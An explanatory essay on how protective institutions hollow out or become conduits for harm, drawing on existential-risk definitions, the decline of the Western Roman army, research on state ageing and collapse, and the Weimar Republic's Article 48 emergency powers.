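# How a civilisation's protective institutions can fail from within

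## Failure from within and overthrow from outside

A household water filter works only while its cartridge is fresh. If nobody changes the cartridge, the filter stays in place and water still runs through it, but the spent carbon catches less and less, and bacteria that settle in it can wash into the glass. The family keeps drinking the water because they trust the filter.

Societies rely on safeguards such as courts, armies, bank regulators, product-safety agencies and rules about who may declare an emergency. An invader or a coup can destroy these from outside. They can also fail from within, over years, while their offices stay open. Historians have long studied such failures one at a time. Researchers who study threats to humanity as a whole turned to them later, partly because their field developed its vocabulary to describe sudden disasters.

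### Terms

A protective institution is a body, rule or procedure whose stated purpose is to prevent a particular kind of harm to the public. Suppose a town has an office that inspects restaurant kitchens and puts a certificate in the window of each restaurant that passes. The office exists to protect diners from food poisoning, and outsiders can judge it by that purpose even if it also collects fees and gives jobs to officials' relatives.

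An institution hollows out when it loses its protective function but keeps its form, name and legal powers. The town's inspection office hollows out if its inspectors start phoning ahead, or if its budget shrinks until each kitchen is visited only once every ten years. A protective institution becomes a conduit when the harm it exists to block reaches people through it. The office is a conduit if diners who would have been wary of a grubby kitchen eat there because they see the office's certificate in the window.

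Capture happens when a regulator comes to favour the interests of those it regulates over the public's. It can happen without bribes, since an inspector who hopes to work for a restaurant chain later has a reason to be lenient with it. Scholars disagree about how capture usually happens, and the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX is a useful case for comparing their theories.

Delegation means giving a protective task to another party, sometimes the one being inspected, as when the inspection office lets restaurants fill in their own hygiene forms. This can be sensible, because a cook knows the kitchen better than an inspector who visits twice a year, and an office that checks a sample of the forms may find more dirt than one that tries to inspect everything itself. The arrangement fails when nobody at the office can tell a true form from a false one any more.

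People who say that a safeguard "has gone" may mean that it has been abolished, that it does nothing, or that it now causes harm, and these call for different remedies. If a council abolishes its restaurant inspectorate, everyone knows, so diners can take their own precautions and opponents can contest the council's vote. If the inspectorate remains but does nothing, diners are just as unprotected and don't know it, while the idle office takes up the money and legal authority that a working one would need. If the inspectorate certifies dirty kitchens, it encourages people to eat food that could make them ill.

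A rough way to tell these conditions apart is to ask what would happen if the body closed tomorrow. Closing a working inspectorate would make more people ill. Closing an idle one would change little, and closing one that has become a conduit would, after some confusion, make fewer people ill. The test applies to functions rather than whole organisations, because most bodies do several jobs and can do one well while doing harm in another.

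### How catastrophe came to mean an event

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. This definition derives from one that Bostrom (2002) gave in *Existential Risks*, when there was little systematic work on the subject. According to *Democratising Risk*, a critical survey of the field, his definitions and some close variants are still the most popular. He graded risks by how many people they affect, how badly, and with what probability. He considered pace only when he divided existential risks into four classes, three of which depend on "posthumanity", his word for a civilisation that advanced technology has transformed.

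| Class | What happens | Some of his examples | His assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a relatively sudden disaster, through accident or on purpose | Nuclear war, an engineered virus, a badly programmed superintelligence, an asteroid | The most obvious kind |
| Crunch | Human life continues, but humanity can never reach posthumanity | Exhausted resources, a world government that freezes progress | Much less probable than a bang |
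| Shriek | Posthumanity arrives, but realises only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable | A repressive global regime, a takeover by one uploaded mind | Substantial probability |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation drifts, gradually and irrevocably, until almost nothing that people value is left | Evolution that erodes human values, slow conquest by aliens | The first is a weighty concern, the second can wait |

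Bostrom lists ten named scenarios and a catch-all for bangs, but only two and a catch-all for whimpers. A hollowed-out court system fits this scheme badly. It isn't a bang, and it can't be a whimper because whimpers begin only once a posthuman civilisation exists. The closest match is a crunch, since Bostrom counts a static social order among the possible causes of a crunch and remarks that many regions struggle to build institutions that can support high growth. But he advises readers not to give crunches a dominant role in their thinking unless technological and economic development slows considerably. The slow failure of present-day institutions therefore belongs, if anywhere, in the class he gives the least weight.

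The preference for bangs was based on the argument that people learned to handle epidemics, earthquakes and industrial accidents by suffering them many times, but cannot learn from extinction this way. Ord (2020) makes the same point in *The Precipice*, writing that existential risks "allow no second chances" and so demand foresight. A slow failure is less worrying by comparison as long as the institutions that would notice and repair it still work, because they have time to act. When those institutions are what is failing, the extra time may help very little.

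Bostrom did warn that a whimper might take a long time to play out and still depend on near-term choices. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) takes up this passage in arguing that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation. Bostrom also described a "good-story bias", a tendency to overrate disasters that make good films and dismiss boring ones. His example of a boring disaster, though, is humankind going extinct suddenly and without warning, which is boring because no hero gets to act. Decades of lax inspection would make an even duller story, but he doesn't mention anything of that kind there.

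Ord's existential risks include an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a world locked into dystopia, but he excludes new dark ages, however terrible, that fall short of destroying humanity's potential for good. His account of the word "catastrophe" is narrower. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes a passage in which he takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" and not a set of events that add up to something bad. He adds that a true existential catastrophe must be the decisive moment of human history, the point at which humanity failed.

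Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, an explanatory post on these definitions, collects passages in which Ord allows for slow catastrophes. He dates a climate catastrophe to the point of no return, when present actions lock in a disaster that may arrive much later. The decisive moment in his account can therefore pass while daily life looks normal. This is close to the idea of a critical threshold, the point after which nobody can contain a threat, which usually comes well before visible collapse.

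His wording seems to rule out a failure that builds up through many events with no deciding moment. This is partly a matter of definition, since a historian can always pick the last date on which rescue was possible and call it the event. People living through the failure lack that hindsight and see a waived inspection or an unfilled vacancy, each of which looks survivable.

More careful definitions have the same problem. Greaves (2023) still assumes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that an existential catastrophe is a type of possible event. She imagines that helping somebody across a road leads, through an unforeseeable chain of effects, to permanent totalitarian rule a century later. She finds it "arguably a little strange", though perhaps not wrong, to call the help itself an existential catastrophe, and turns to definitions based on how far an event lowers the expected value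 of the future. Such a definition handles uncertainty better, but it could still miss a hundred small changes to a regulator if each is judged separately, because none of them lowers the expected value by much, even if together they do.

Recent work on AI ties catastrophe less closely to a single event. Kasirzadeh distinguishes a decisive hypothesis, in which one abrupt, large-scale event does the damage, from an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms weaken a society until a trigger causes collapse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) acknowledges that even a rapid collapse with an identifiable trigger results partly from vulnerability that built up beforehand. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats existential catastrophe as a set of possible endpoints and gives gradual, permanent disempowerment a separate probability branch.

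### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

The objection to treating sudden events as the standard case is older than these papers on AI. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) argue it from the standpoint of law and policy in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a chapter they first presented at a Cambridge conference in 2016. They were therefore responding to the literature that followed Bostrom, not to Ord's later book. They broadly accept Bostrom's account of the outcome to avoid, but argue that researchers studying the routes to it had kept an "event-focus", counting only discrete events that would lead to humanity's end directly and fairly soon. A global nuclear war might be enough to end humanity, but humanity could also end without one. Slower processes could lead to the same result, possibly with a higher probability, although Liu and colleagues offer no estimate of that probability.

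In place of the single event they put a formula familiar from the study of natural disasters:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is an external source of peril. Vulnerability is a weakness within human social, political, economic or legal systems that makes people more likely to succumb to a hazard. Exposure is the contact between the hazard and the vulnerability. For example, a major earthquake is a risk only if buildings, or social and institutional arrangements, could fail at that magnitude and are in an earthquake zone.

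The formula has no units, and putting numbers into it would be odd. The multiplication signs mean that each factor scales the others, so a modest hazard can do enormous damage where vulnerability is high.

In the earthquake case, suppose a city on the fault line has an office that checks the strength of new buildings, and over twenty years the office begins to approve weak concrete. The risk grows with every approval, even though the fault and the number of people living on it stay the same. A seismologist who watched only the fault would miss the increase.

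Liu and colleagues concede that good protective institutions make no difference against some hazards. If a physics experiment made the Earth's neighbourhood uninhabitable, good building inspectors would be no help, and the only sensible policy would be to address the hazard directly. The opposite extreme is "existential vulnerability", in which a society is so weak that an ordinary shock is enough to make it collapse. The collapse still needs a trigger, but this may be an insignificant event or a long run of minor ones that nobody notices.

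Research on past collapses gives this some support. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, review that literature and report a consensus that a particular hazard may start a collapse, but feedbacks inside the society carry it through. They also observe that early work on global catastrophe often treated risk as nearly the same as hazard. To explain the alternative, they compare a society to a ball resting in a valley. Small shocks push the ball up the slope and it rolls back. If the valley becomes shallower, a push the ball once recovered from can send it over the edge into a worse valley. The comparison suits hollowing out fairly well, because the ball lies just as still in a shallow valley as in a deep one.

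Arnscheidt and colleagues borrow a definition of resilience as the capacity to absorb a disturbance and keep essentially the same function, structure, identity and feedbacks. This definition rests on the assumption that all four survive or fail more or less together. But a hollowed-out institution keeps its structure and identity while losing its function.

The formula fits a conduit less well, because it treats the hazard as external. A building office that approves weak concrete increases vulnerability. If families move into the weak buildings because of its certificate, the office also increases exposure, so a single body affects two factors that the formula treats separately. Arnscheidt and colleagues also point out that many of the gravest hazards, including nuclear weapons, arise within the global system. For institutional failure, the formula is best used as a list of factors to examine.

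### Four kinds of vulnerability

Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how they come to exist. Ontological vulnerability comes with being human in this universe, and law can do almost nothing about it. People need air, food and water, they age, and their chemistry works only under the present laws of physics.

Passive vulnerability comes from the absence of a defence. Nobody has built a warning system for supervolcanoes or a programme to deflect asteroids, and the world lacks effective global bodies for managing crises. The legal counterpart is omission, the failure to act. A defence may be absent because an institution was abolished or because nobody ever founded one.

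Active vulnerability exists "in spite of / because of" the social structures in place. Its counterpart in law is negligence, in which somebody acts but without the care that would prevent foreseeable harm. Some of it is built into equipment, such as security flaws in computer chips used worldwide. Some is cultural, such as an ingrained distrust of government that undercuts the response to a disaster. The institutional examples Liu and colleagues give include narrow bureaucratic interests and perverse incentives that block coordination even on known dangers. Another is officials' overconfidence in their ability to foresee risks, which leads them to underestimate rare and extreme events.

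An intended vulnerability is a weakness that somebody knowingly maintains for a purpose. An intelligence service, for example, may learn of a flaw in the software that runs critical infrastructure and keep it secret in order to exploit it against a rival. The American nuclear posture combines centralised launch authority with early-warning systems that can err, giving up some safety for readiness and deterrence.

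Hollowing out falls mainly under active vulnerability, and the phrase "in spite of / because of" matches two of the conditions that the restaurant inspectorate illustrated. When an office exists but does nothing, the weakness persists in spite of it, and when the office has become a conduit, people are in danger because of it. This match extends the typology, which doesn't name capture or delegation; its closest entry is perverse incentives. Liu and colleagues do discuss a related problem, iatrogenesis, the medical term for a complication caused by the healer, but they use it to mean new dangers that arise from well-meant attempts to reduce existential risk.

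Liu and colleagues call the line between active and passive institutional vulnerability "admittedly thin", and suggest that recklessness may separate the two. They class an "unwillingness to know" as passive. This describes many hollowed-out regulators, whose inspectors still come to work but fail by omission because they have stopped looking. Active vulnerability involves intention, though the intention may not extend to the harm that follows. A leader who fills a court with loyalists weakens it deliberately to stay in power, but may not intend the harm that the weakened court later allows. An institution can also move from one kind of vulnerability to the other, as when a powerful group works to preserve a weakness that began as neglect.

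This typology is so broad that almost any defect in public life could count as a vulnerability, from global diets to greeting customs. Liu and colleagues admit that the added complexity makes it harder to frame a response, and they give no way of ranking the entries. The remedy is to follow particular institutions closely enough to see whether their decay contributed to a later disaster or merely happened around the same time.

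### What to ask of each case

None of the historical cases, from the army of the Western Roman Empire to the credit-rating agencies of 2008, was an existential catastrophe. They provide evidence about how protective institutions fail from within, but how far that evidence applies to larger dangers remains open. Asking the same five questions about each case makes them comparable.

- What was the institution for? The answer has to come from its stated purpose at the time. Without it, any unpopular decision can pass for decay.
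- What changed inside it? Money, staff, incentives, legal powers and the division of labour can each shift while the name stays the same. An account that names no such change may be describing a sound institution that met an overwhelming enemy.
- Who could see the change? Insiders may have known and had no means to act, or outsiders may have had the means and seen only the certificate. Sometimes the warnings were public and people had reasons to discount them.
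- What was the final blow? If it was small by the standards of shocks that the same institution had survived before, vulnerability probably did much of the work. If it was far larger than anything earlier, overthrow from outside is the simpler explanation.
- Did anyone reverse the damage? Recovery shows that the institution had not passed a critical threshold. Where recovery failed, the reason matters, because people who profit from a weakened safeguard will often defend it, and they may by then control the offices that would have to approve the repair.

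## The Western Roman Empire and its army

The Roman army's job was to keep enemies out of the provinces and keep the emperor on his throne. In 476 Odoacer, an officer of that army, deposed the emperor in Italy and did not appoint another. Historians have argued ever since about whether internal decay or outside attack ended the western empire. Edward Gibbon, whose history of the empire's decline and fall began to appear in 1776, put most of the blame on the Romans themselves. By 1984 the German historian Alexander Demandt had counted 210 explanations. The army is a good place to compare the two main ones, decay and attack, because it was the state's largest expense and because several of the men who broke up the western empire had served in it.

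### From Roman regiments to allied armies

In 376, large groups of Goths fleeing the Huns asked to cross the Danube into Roman territory. The eastern emperor Valens let some of them in. The Roman officers responsible for feeding them instead sold them food at ruinous prices, and the Goths rebelled. On 9 August 378, near Adrianople (now Edirne in Turkey), they killed Valens and about two-thirds of his army, according to Ammianus Marcellinus, a former soldier who wrote the main contemporary history.

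The Romans failed to destroy the Goths in the years that followed, and in 382 the new eastern emperor, Theodosius I, made peace with them. The Goths received land inside the empire and owed military service in return. Emperors had recruited foreigners for centuries, but mostly as individuals who joined Roman regiments, drew Roman pay and obeyed Roman officers. On the usual view, the Goths fought after 382 as allies in their own contingents. The text of the treaty does not survive, and historians dispute how far the Goths kept their own leaders. If the usual view is right, Theodosius took a risk by delegating part of the empire's defence to the people who had just broken through it.

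The bargain with the Goths made sense in the short run because they were already armed and nearby, while replacing the men lost at Adrianople would take years. It caused difficulty later because an allied army could negotiate as a body, whereas an unpaid Roman regiment might desert or mutiny. The allied army's leader also kept his position only as long as he won food, money and land for his followers.

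Alaric led Gothic troops for Theodosius against a western usurper in 394. Many Goths died in the battle, and Alaric rebelled the following year. By about 397 the eastern court had given him a senior military command in Illyricum, in the western Balkans. He later worked with Stilicho, the general who ran the western government. In 408 the western emperor Honorius had Stilicho executed, and Roman soldiers in Italy murdered the families of allied troops stationed there. Thousands of those troops joined Alaric. He asked Honorius for gold, grain, land and another Roman command, and he set up a rival emperor who gave him the command. When negotiations failed again, he sacked Rome in August 410. His demands suggest that he wanted a secure post inside the Roman state and had no plan to end it.

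Around 399 Synesius of Cyrene, a Greek writer at the eastern court, urged the emperor to stop relying on Gothic soldiers and raise an army from his own subjects. A year later Gainas, a Gothic general in Roman service, briefly controlled Constantinople. The eastern court defeated him with an army under Fravitta, who was also a Goth. Foreign officers therefore did not by themselves bring down the eastern government, which could still pay enough troops to defeat one commander with another.

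By 476, soldiers from beyond the old frontier made up most of the government's army in Italy, and they wanted land. Their general, Orestes, had driven out the emperor Julius Nepos the year before and put his own young son, Romulus, on the throne. When Orestes refused the soldiers' demand, they made Odoacer their leader, killed Orestes and sent Romulus into retirement. Nepos continued to claim the title from across the Adriatic until his death in 480.

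The pay dispute that ended the government in Italy in 476 was a very small military event. Adrianople had destroyed a field army and killed an emperor, yet the eastern empire outlived that battle by more than a thousand years. Many historians think the western empire was past saving well before 476 because it had lost the taxes that paid for soldiers, so this contrast does not settle the question in favour of internal decay.

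### How lost provinces meant fewer soldiers

The process ran in a loop:

1. Taxes, mostly on farmland, paid for the army. A province that an enemy occupied paid nothing, and one that an enemy had plundered paid less.
2. The court, the officials and the city of Rome still cost nearly as much as before, so most of the cut fell on the soldiers. Suppose a government collects 100 units of tax, spends 30 on these fixed costs and 70 on troops. If it loses a third of its revenue, it has about 37 left for troops, which is little more than half.
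3. With fewer regular soldiers, the government had to abandon some districts or bring in allied armies to hold them. It often paid allies with land or local revenue because it lacked cash, and this shrank the tax base again.
4. Allied leaders then commanded much of the force in the region. When the government could not meet their demands they could seize more territory, and revenue fell further.

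North Africa mattered most in this loop. It was rich and supplied grain to Rome. No major enemy bordered it, so it cost little to defend, and much of its tax revenue could pay for soldiers elsewhere. In 429 the Vandals crossed into it from Spain. The later historian Procopius put their number at 80,000, and modern estimates suggest about 20,000 fighters. They took Carthage in 439, and a treaty in 442 left them with the best provinces. They also gained ports and a fleet, so the empire needed many more troops to defend coasts that had previously needed few.

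Laws of the emperor Valentinian III record the damage. In one, from 444 or 445, he admitted that tax receipts could not feed and clothe the existing soldiers, let alone new recruits, and introduced a sales tax to help. In another, from 445, he cut taxes to an eighth of their former level in two African provinces that the Vandals had handed back. The government therefore knew what was happening, and it tried to reverse the loss. In 468 the eastern and western courts sent a huge fleet to retake Africa, but the Vandals burned much of the fleet off the coast. If the western empire had a critical threshold, 439 and 468 are better candidates than 476.

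Historians on both sides accept most of this account. They disagree about what set the loop going and why nobody managed to stop it.

### Invasion or civil war

Peter Heather, in *The Fall of the Roman Empire* (2005), argues that the cause was external. The Huns, in his account, drove other peoples into the empire in two waves, around 376 and between 405 and 408, and the empire lost land and taxes as a result. *Rome's Fall and Europe's Rise* (2007), a review essay, reports that he calls the invasions an "exogenous shock" and accepts no earlier weakening from within. It traces this view to A. H. M. Jones, a mid-twentieth-century historian who judged the late empire a basically healthy state that broke under outside pressure.

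Heather's case rests mainly on archaeology and the survival of the eastern empire. Archaeologists have found prosperous farming in much of the fourth-century empire, which is hard to reconcile with the older picture of an economy in long decay. The eastern half had similar laws, taxes and army organisation but survived, which suggests that bad institutions alone did not bring down the West. The East's richest provinces, in Egypt, Syria and Asia Minor, lay beyond the reach of armies that crossed the Danube, so the eastern court kept its revenue through its worst defeats.

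Bryan Ward-Perkins agrees about the invaders but gives more weight to conditions inside the empire. According to *Rome's Fall and Europe's Rise*, he argues that Roman producers had become so specialised, and so dependent on long-distance trade, that an outside shock did more harm than it would have done to a simpler economy. In Liu and colleagues' terms, he accepts that the empire was vulnerable but still treats the hazard as the cause.

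On the other side, Adrian Goldsworthy starts *How Rome Fell* (2009) with the death of Marcus Aurelius in 180 and the century of civil wars that followed. He argues that emperors came to care more about surviving the next usurper than about governing well. They split up commands and distrusted able generals, which made it harder both to rebel and to fight a foreign enemy. On this account, the army weakened because protecting the emperor from other Romans displaced protecting the provinces. Omissi (2022), in *Civil war and the end of the Roman Empire*, likewise blames civil wars that had become endemic from the third century, and treats invasion as secondary.

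In the fifth century, western Roman commanders repeatedly fought each other. In 407 a usurper, Constantine III, took the army of Britain to Gaul, which Vandals, Alans and Sueves had already invaded across the Rhine. The emperor Honorius's generals dealt with Constantine before they dealt with the invaders. In 427 the western court sent troops to Africa against its own commander there, Bonifatius, and two years later the Vandals landed. In 432 Bonifatius, by then back in favour, fought Aetius, the court's other leading general, in Italy and died of his wounds.

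Guy Halsall, a historian at the University of York, reverses the usual order of cause and effect. He argues that the western government's political breakdown came first and drew the barbarian groups in, because nobody kept them out and because Roman factions wanted them as troops.

Ian Garrick-Mason, who reviewed Heather and Ward-Perkins for *The Spectator*, notes that Heather concedes "limitations" in the Roman system, including repeated infighting, but observes that these existed from the beginning and so do not amount to decline. This is a fair reply to the claim that the empire got steadily worse. It is a weaker reply to the claim that infighting had always left the empire exposed, and that it was lucky until stronger enemies arrived. Garrick-Mason also thinks the barbarians must have perceived Roman weakness, since many of them feared the Huns more than the Romans. Their fear is limited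 evidence of this, because refugees usually fear the army chasing them more than one they have not met.

Dates could show which position fits each province. If Roman coins, officials and large country houses disappeared before any foreign army arrived, political breakdown came first. If they lasted until an invasion and then vanished, the invasion did the damage. Britain supports the internal explanation fairly well, because regular coin supplies stopped soon after 400 and Constantine took the army away in 407, while large-scale Saxon conquest came later. Africa seems to fit Heather's argument better, because it was wealthy and mostly peaceful until the Vandals came, although the fighting of 427 may have helped them.

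A record of where the army lost its regiments would help even more. The *Notitia Dignitatum*, an official register of posts and units, lists a large western field army in the early fifth century, but many of its regiments were frontier garrisons promoted to fill gaps. These promotions kept the army near much of its former size on paper. The register does not record which battles destroyed the original regiments. If most were lost fighting usurpers, Goldsworthy and Omissi have the better explanation, and if most were lost fighting invaders, Heather does. The loss of Africa is probably the best single argument for blaming outside attack. But a few thousand more men might have held Africa, and the failure to defend it is a good argument that Roman politics made the damage far worse.

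### Whether states weaken with age

One empire cannot show whether states in general grow weaker as they get older. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, looked for a pattern across hundreds of premodern states. They used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers apply to deaths and engineers to machine failures. For each age, the calculation is

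risk of ending at age *t* = states that ended at age *t* ÷ states that had reached age *t*

Statisticians call this quantity a hazard rate, though the term does not imply an outside danger. If age makes no difference, the rate is a constant, λ, and the share of states still standing after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). A state in its two-hundredth year is then as likely to end that year as a state in its first.

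Luke Kemp, who co-wrote the study, described the sample in a BBC article that Bangladesh Post reprinted as *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025). The team analysed 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800, drawn from its own dataset, MOROS. It then repeated the analysis on 291 polities from Seshat, a separate historical databank. In both, the risk of ending rose over roughly the first two centuries and then stayed level. The rise remained when the team left out dynasties, which tend to be short-lived because families run out of heirs or quarrel over the succession.

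The levelling off makes the comparison with human ageing inexact. *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse, suggests analysis* (2023), a press release from the Santa Fe Institute, notes that a person's risk of death keeps doubling every six or seven years, so almost nobody lives far past 100, whereas a few states lasted much longer than the rest. A state's risk of collapse stops climbing at 200 years, an age that the headline of Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) wrongly treats as a typical lifespan.

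Other researchers have found no ageing. Arbesman (2011) studied 42 ancient empires and found that risk stayed constant with age. Harper, in *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences*, reached the same result with 87 civilisations from an earlier list of Kemp's, and put the risk at 0.35% a year. Harper's evidence has some problems, however. The fitted curve starts at about 107 civilisations, but the data contain only 87. A lower risk in the early years would produce this sort of misfit. Harper also gives a half-life of about 82 years, but a risk of 0.35% a year implies one of about 198. Another of Harper's papers, *A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences*, reports that risk does depend on age for civilisations of the same period. The result of Scheffer and colleagues is better supported, because it rests on larger samples and was checked against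 a second databank, but the question is still open.

Even if the pattern is real, it reveals very little about causes. Scheffer and colleagues list environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and extractive institutions (ones that take from the many for the benefit of a few) as possible reasons for the rise, but they did not test these against each other. Scheffer told the magazine Resource that declining resilience may be part of the explanation, and the magazine states that the statistics do not show why states end. Archaeologists have some evidence that early European farmers and the Pueblo societies of the American Southwest recovered more slowly from droughts and other shocks shortly before they collapsed. Most premodern states left no records good enough for a similar check.

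The word "end" also covers very different events. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) explains that a state's entry may end when its government and economy collapse, when its form of government changes, as when Rome went from republic to empire, or when a coup replaces one ruling group with another. A coup against an old dynasty and the abandonment of every city in a region add equally to the same curve. The dates follow the conventions of historians, who often disagree. CSER, the Cambridge research centre that hosts the dataset, also offers a stricter version in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years, and it advises users to run their analysis on all the versions.

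The rules for inclusion in MOROS may produce some of the apparent ageing. A polity counts as a state only if its institutions can work without the personal charisma of its ruler. A kingdom that fell apart when its founder died would tend to be excluded, which would make young states look safer than they were. Selection could also explain why the risk levels off after 200 years. If fragile states fall first, the survivors are sturdier, and the average risk can hold steady while each remaining state is still getting weaker.

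The curve is of little use for judging a single case such as Rome, because the western empire's age depends on the start date chosen. If the empire began with Augustus in 27 BC, it was about 500 years old in 476 and had spent three centuries on the level part of the curve, where risk no longer rises with age. If it began with the final division between East and West in 395, it was 81 and still fairly young.

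Computer models can at least supply mechanisms that the statistics leave out. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* simulates farming states whose elites multiply until there are too few good positions for them and the state breaks down. About 30% of all the simulated states ended that way and their neighbours annexed the rest, but the largest empires all ended through internal crisis, because few rivals were strong enough to conquer them. The result follows partly from the assumption that every such state must eventually run out of positions, so it is not evidence that Rome did. Lawson and Oak (2014), in *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability*, model factions that choose between accepting the political order and rebelling at some loss to themselves. A little discontent is usually harmless, but after enough political inequality has built up, the same amount can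 bring the state down suddenly. Their state is least stable when its leaders are most powerful, so outsiders who judged it by its wars and spending would think it strong at that point.

### Whether collapse harmed ordinary people

In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of collapse that draws on the ageing study, Kemp disputes the assumption behind all of this that the end of a state is a loss. His "Goliaths" are large states that rest on the threat of violence through armies, police and other agencies, and he argues that the greed of their oligarchs eventually breaks them. According to Toohey's *Why societal collapse might not be the catastrophe we imagine* (2025), Kemp holds that past collapses often benefited "the 99%". One of his modern examples, according to the Kirkus Reviews review of the book, is Somalia, which he thinks was better off without its dictatorship, even with warlords in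 control.

The late Roman West suits Kemp's argument in some ways. In his BBC article, he cites a calculation that its wealth inequality had reached three-quarters of the theoretical maximum, at which one person would own everything beyond what the rest need to survive. Between 435 and 441, peasants, escaped slaves and some dispossessed landowners were among those who rebelled against the imperial government in north-western Gaul. Historians usually attribute the revolt to heavy taxes, conscription and insecurity. The government sent Roman troops and Alan allies to suppress it. For these people the army had come close to being a conduit, since they paid for soldiers who no longer kept them safe and who then attacked them.

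In *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), Ward-Perkins uses archaeological evidence to argue the opposite, that the fall threw people in the West back to living standards typical of prehistoric times. Roman trade had carried everyday goods far down the social scale, as *Rome's Fall and Europe's Rise* notes, so its disappearance hurt poorer people as well as the rich. High inequality supports his argument as much as Kemp's, because people who live close to subsistence gain if the tax collector leaves but are also the first to go hungry if trade fails or raiders take the harvest.

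The written evidence isn't enough to decide between them, because hardly any peasants left a record. According to Peace Magazine's *Goliath's Curse* (2026), Kemp accepts that 99.99% of the population is missing from the history of these millennia. Skeletons help a little, since adult height reflects childhood nutrition, but survivors would also be expected to be taller if many people had died and left more land to the rest. Kemp's dataset doesn't fill the gap either, because his 2024 account of it lists the consequences of each state's end as something he still hopes to add. The claim that most people benefited therefore has to rest on individual cases.

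Reviewers have had other doubts. Andrew Lynch in *The Irish Times* placed the book in the "great unifying theory" genre, and Insights' *5000 Years of Civilisation Laid Bare*, though sympathetic, found that Kemp tends to repeat his argument. A single theory is especially hard to apply to the West after Rome, where people's fortunes depended on where they lived and what replaced the empire. A tenant farmer in Gaul may well have been better off if his new Gothic lord took less than the Roman tax collector had, but a potter in Italy who had sold his wares overseas lost his living.

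## Emergency powers in the Weimar Republic

The Weimar Republic, Germany's first democracy, was named after the town where a national assembly wrote its constitution in 1919. Article 48 of that constitution gave the president emergency powers so that he could defend the new state against revolt. From 1930 three chancellors in a row used those powers to govern without a parliamentary majority, and in 1933 Adolf Hitler used them to jail his opponents and take over the German states. Historians can follow parliament's loss of power almost week by week, because its clerks indexed the emergency decrees and the attempts to repeal them.

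### What Article 48 allowed

*The Weimar Constitution (August 11, 1919)*, as translated in German History in Documents and Images, allows the Reich President to act when "public order and security are seriously disturbed or endangered". He "may take the measures necessary for their restoration", with the army's help if he needs it, and may suspend seven basic rights, including personal liberty, free speech, free assembly and property. A separate paragraph lets him use the army against a state government that neglects its legal duties.

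The constitution put two checks on this power. Under Article 50, the chancellor or a minister had to countersign every presidential decree. The president also had to inform the Reichstag, the elected lower house, without delay, and it could annul the measures by a simple majority. The constitution left the details to a later law, but the Reichstag never passed one.

Both checks were weaker than they look, because the president had power over the people who applied them. He appointed and dismissed the chancellor, so the man who countersigned a decree owed him his job. Under Article 25 he could also dissolve the Reichstag, though only once for the same reason. An election had to follow within 60 days, and the new Reichstag had to meet within 30 days after that. A president who objected to a vote to annul a decree could therefore govern without parliament for up to three months.

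According to the Deutsches Historisches Museum, the drafters of the constitution made the presidency strong to counterbalance parliament and to provide an "Ersatzkaiser" (substitute emperor) for the many Germans who thought the state still needed a monarch's functions. The drafters expected a president to protect the republic from a reckless parliament and gave less thought to the danger that a president might threaten it.

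### Ebert's decrees and two failed putsches

The first president, the Social Democrat Friedrich Ebert, used Article 48 heavily. Morsey (1992), in *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933*, counts 136 emergency decrees and six enabling acts between 1919 and 1923. An enabling act is a law by which parliament temporarily lets the cabinet make laws. In those years Germany faced armed uprisings on the left and the right, a foreign occupation of its main industrial region, and hyperinflation. Ebert usually acted with the agreement of the cabinet and parliament.

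President Friedrich Ebert stretched Article 48 beyond public order to taxes and the currency, and in January 1924 his government used it to abolish trial by jury to save money. Some of these measures stayed in force long after the emergency had passed. *Ausnahmezustand und Notverordnungen*, the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's online register taken from Reichstag records, lists a decree of March 1931 that repealed seven others from 1923 and 1924, including one about minting small coins.

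The enabling acts of 1923 had firmer limits. The historian Stibbe traces them back to wartime ideas and argues that the centrist parties saw them as a temporary dictatorship on parliament's terms, preferable to handing full powers to the army. The act of October 1923 would lapse if the cabinet's party make-up changed, which happened within weeks, when the Social Democrats left.

The republic also survived two attempts to overthrow it by force. In March 1920 the government ordered a naval brigade of several thousand volunteers to disband. Its men instead marched into Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, as chancellor. The army's leaders in Berlin would not fire on them, and Ebert and most of his ministers fled. The Social Democrats and the trade unions then called a general strike, which left the capital without trams, gas or electricity. Senior civil servants ignored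 Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to pay him. He gave up after four days.

On 8 November 1923 Hitler took the leaders of Bavaria hostage in a Munich beer hall and proclaimed a national government. They promised to support him but broke their promise as soon as they got away. That night Ebert used Article 48 to give executive power across Germany to the army's commander, Hans von Seeckt. The next day Hitler led about 2,000 men through the city, and the Bavarian police opened fire. More than a dozen marchers and four policemen died, and the other marchers fled. Seeckt handed back his emergency powers early in 1924.

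These defences were less reliable than the results suggest. Seeckt had been one of the generals who refused to fight Kapp's troops. The Bavarian leaders had been considering their own move against Berlin, and a Munich court sentenced Hitler to five years but released him before the end of 1924. Still, it helped the republic that in both putsches officials could tell the lawful government from the plotters. An official who received an order from Kapp knew that someone else was the lawful chancellor.

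### How dissolution disabled the Reichstag's veto

Ebert died in 1925, and voters replaced him with Paul von Hindenburg, a wartime field marshal and a monarchist. The last cabinet with a majority in the Reichstag, under the Social Democrat Hermann Müller, broke up on 27 March 1930 over unemployment insurance. The unions wanted to raise contributions from 3.5 to 4 per cent of wages, and the employers' allies in the coalition wanted to cut benefits.

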